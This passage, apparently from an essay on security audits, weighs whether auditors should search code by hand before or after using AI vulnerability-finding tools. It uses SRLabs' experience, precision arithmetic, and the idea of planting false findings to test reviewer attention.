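SRLabs has its auditors search by hand first and uses AI for vulnerability discovery only at the end, to look for anything they missed. It reasons that a team that starts with AI spends its time sorting the tool's output before it understands the system. This order also keeps the tool's verdicts from influencing the auditors' search. In 2025 the late check found a few real flaws, some of high severity, but the tools missed most of the critical flaws that the auditors had found. Current models would probably miss fewer.

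Auditors who search by hand first spend hours looking for flaws a tool could have found quickly. A firm can decide where to start by comparing the auditor hours needed per confirmed flaw with each method. At SRLabs' 2025 precision of about 20%, and 1.5 hours per check, each real finding from the tool would take 7.5 hours. If auditors find a comparable flaw by hand every five hours, they should search by hand first. At 90% precision, each real finding from the tool would take 1.7 hours, so the firm should check the tool's findings first. The comparison is fair only if the flaws are of similar severity, because finding many trivial bugs doesn't make up for missing one that allows theft.

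Starting with AI also lets developers fix routine flaws before the auditors arrive. But the experiment by Tufano and colleagues suggests that auditors who begin with the tool's list will look mainly at the code it flags. A firm that uses this order should set aside hours for code the tool didn't mention, and keep them even when the queue of findings grows.

It may be better to divide the work, with auditors searching the permission checks and business rules by hand while the tool searches the whole program. Neither list of findings would be shared until both searches were finished. Practitioners in the Pentest-Tools survey consistently named business logic as AI's biggest limitation, so auditors are most likely to add something there. Where the two searches overlap, the separate lists can also be used to estimate, by capture–recapture, how many flaws both missed. No experiment has compared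 this arrangement with the other two in a security audit.

With any of these orders, a firm can plant errors to test whether its reviewers are still paying attention. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. An audit firm could write false findings in the tool's usual style and mix them into the queue. If reviewers accept three out of 20, they miss an estimated 15% of false findings, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 36%. At 1.5 hours each, those 20 checks would take half of the two reviewers' week, so the firm would have to spread them over several months. Planting false findings would also make them more common, which might help reviewers notice them.

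The firm needs a private list of the planted findings so that none of them reaches a client or maintainer. These findings test only whether reviewers reject false claims. To learn whether auditors still search code that the tool has marked safe, the firm would have to plant a bug in a test copy of that code and see whether anyone finds it.
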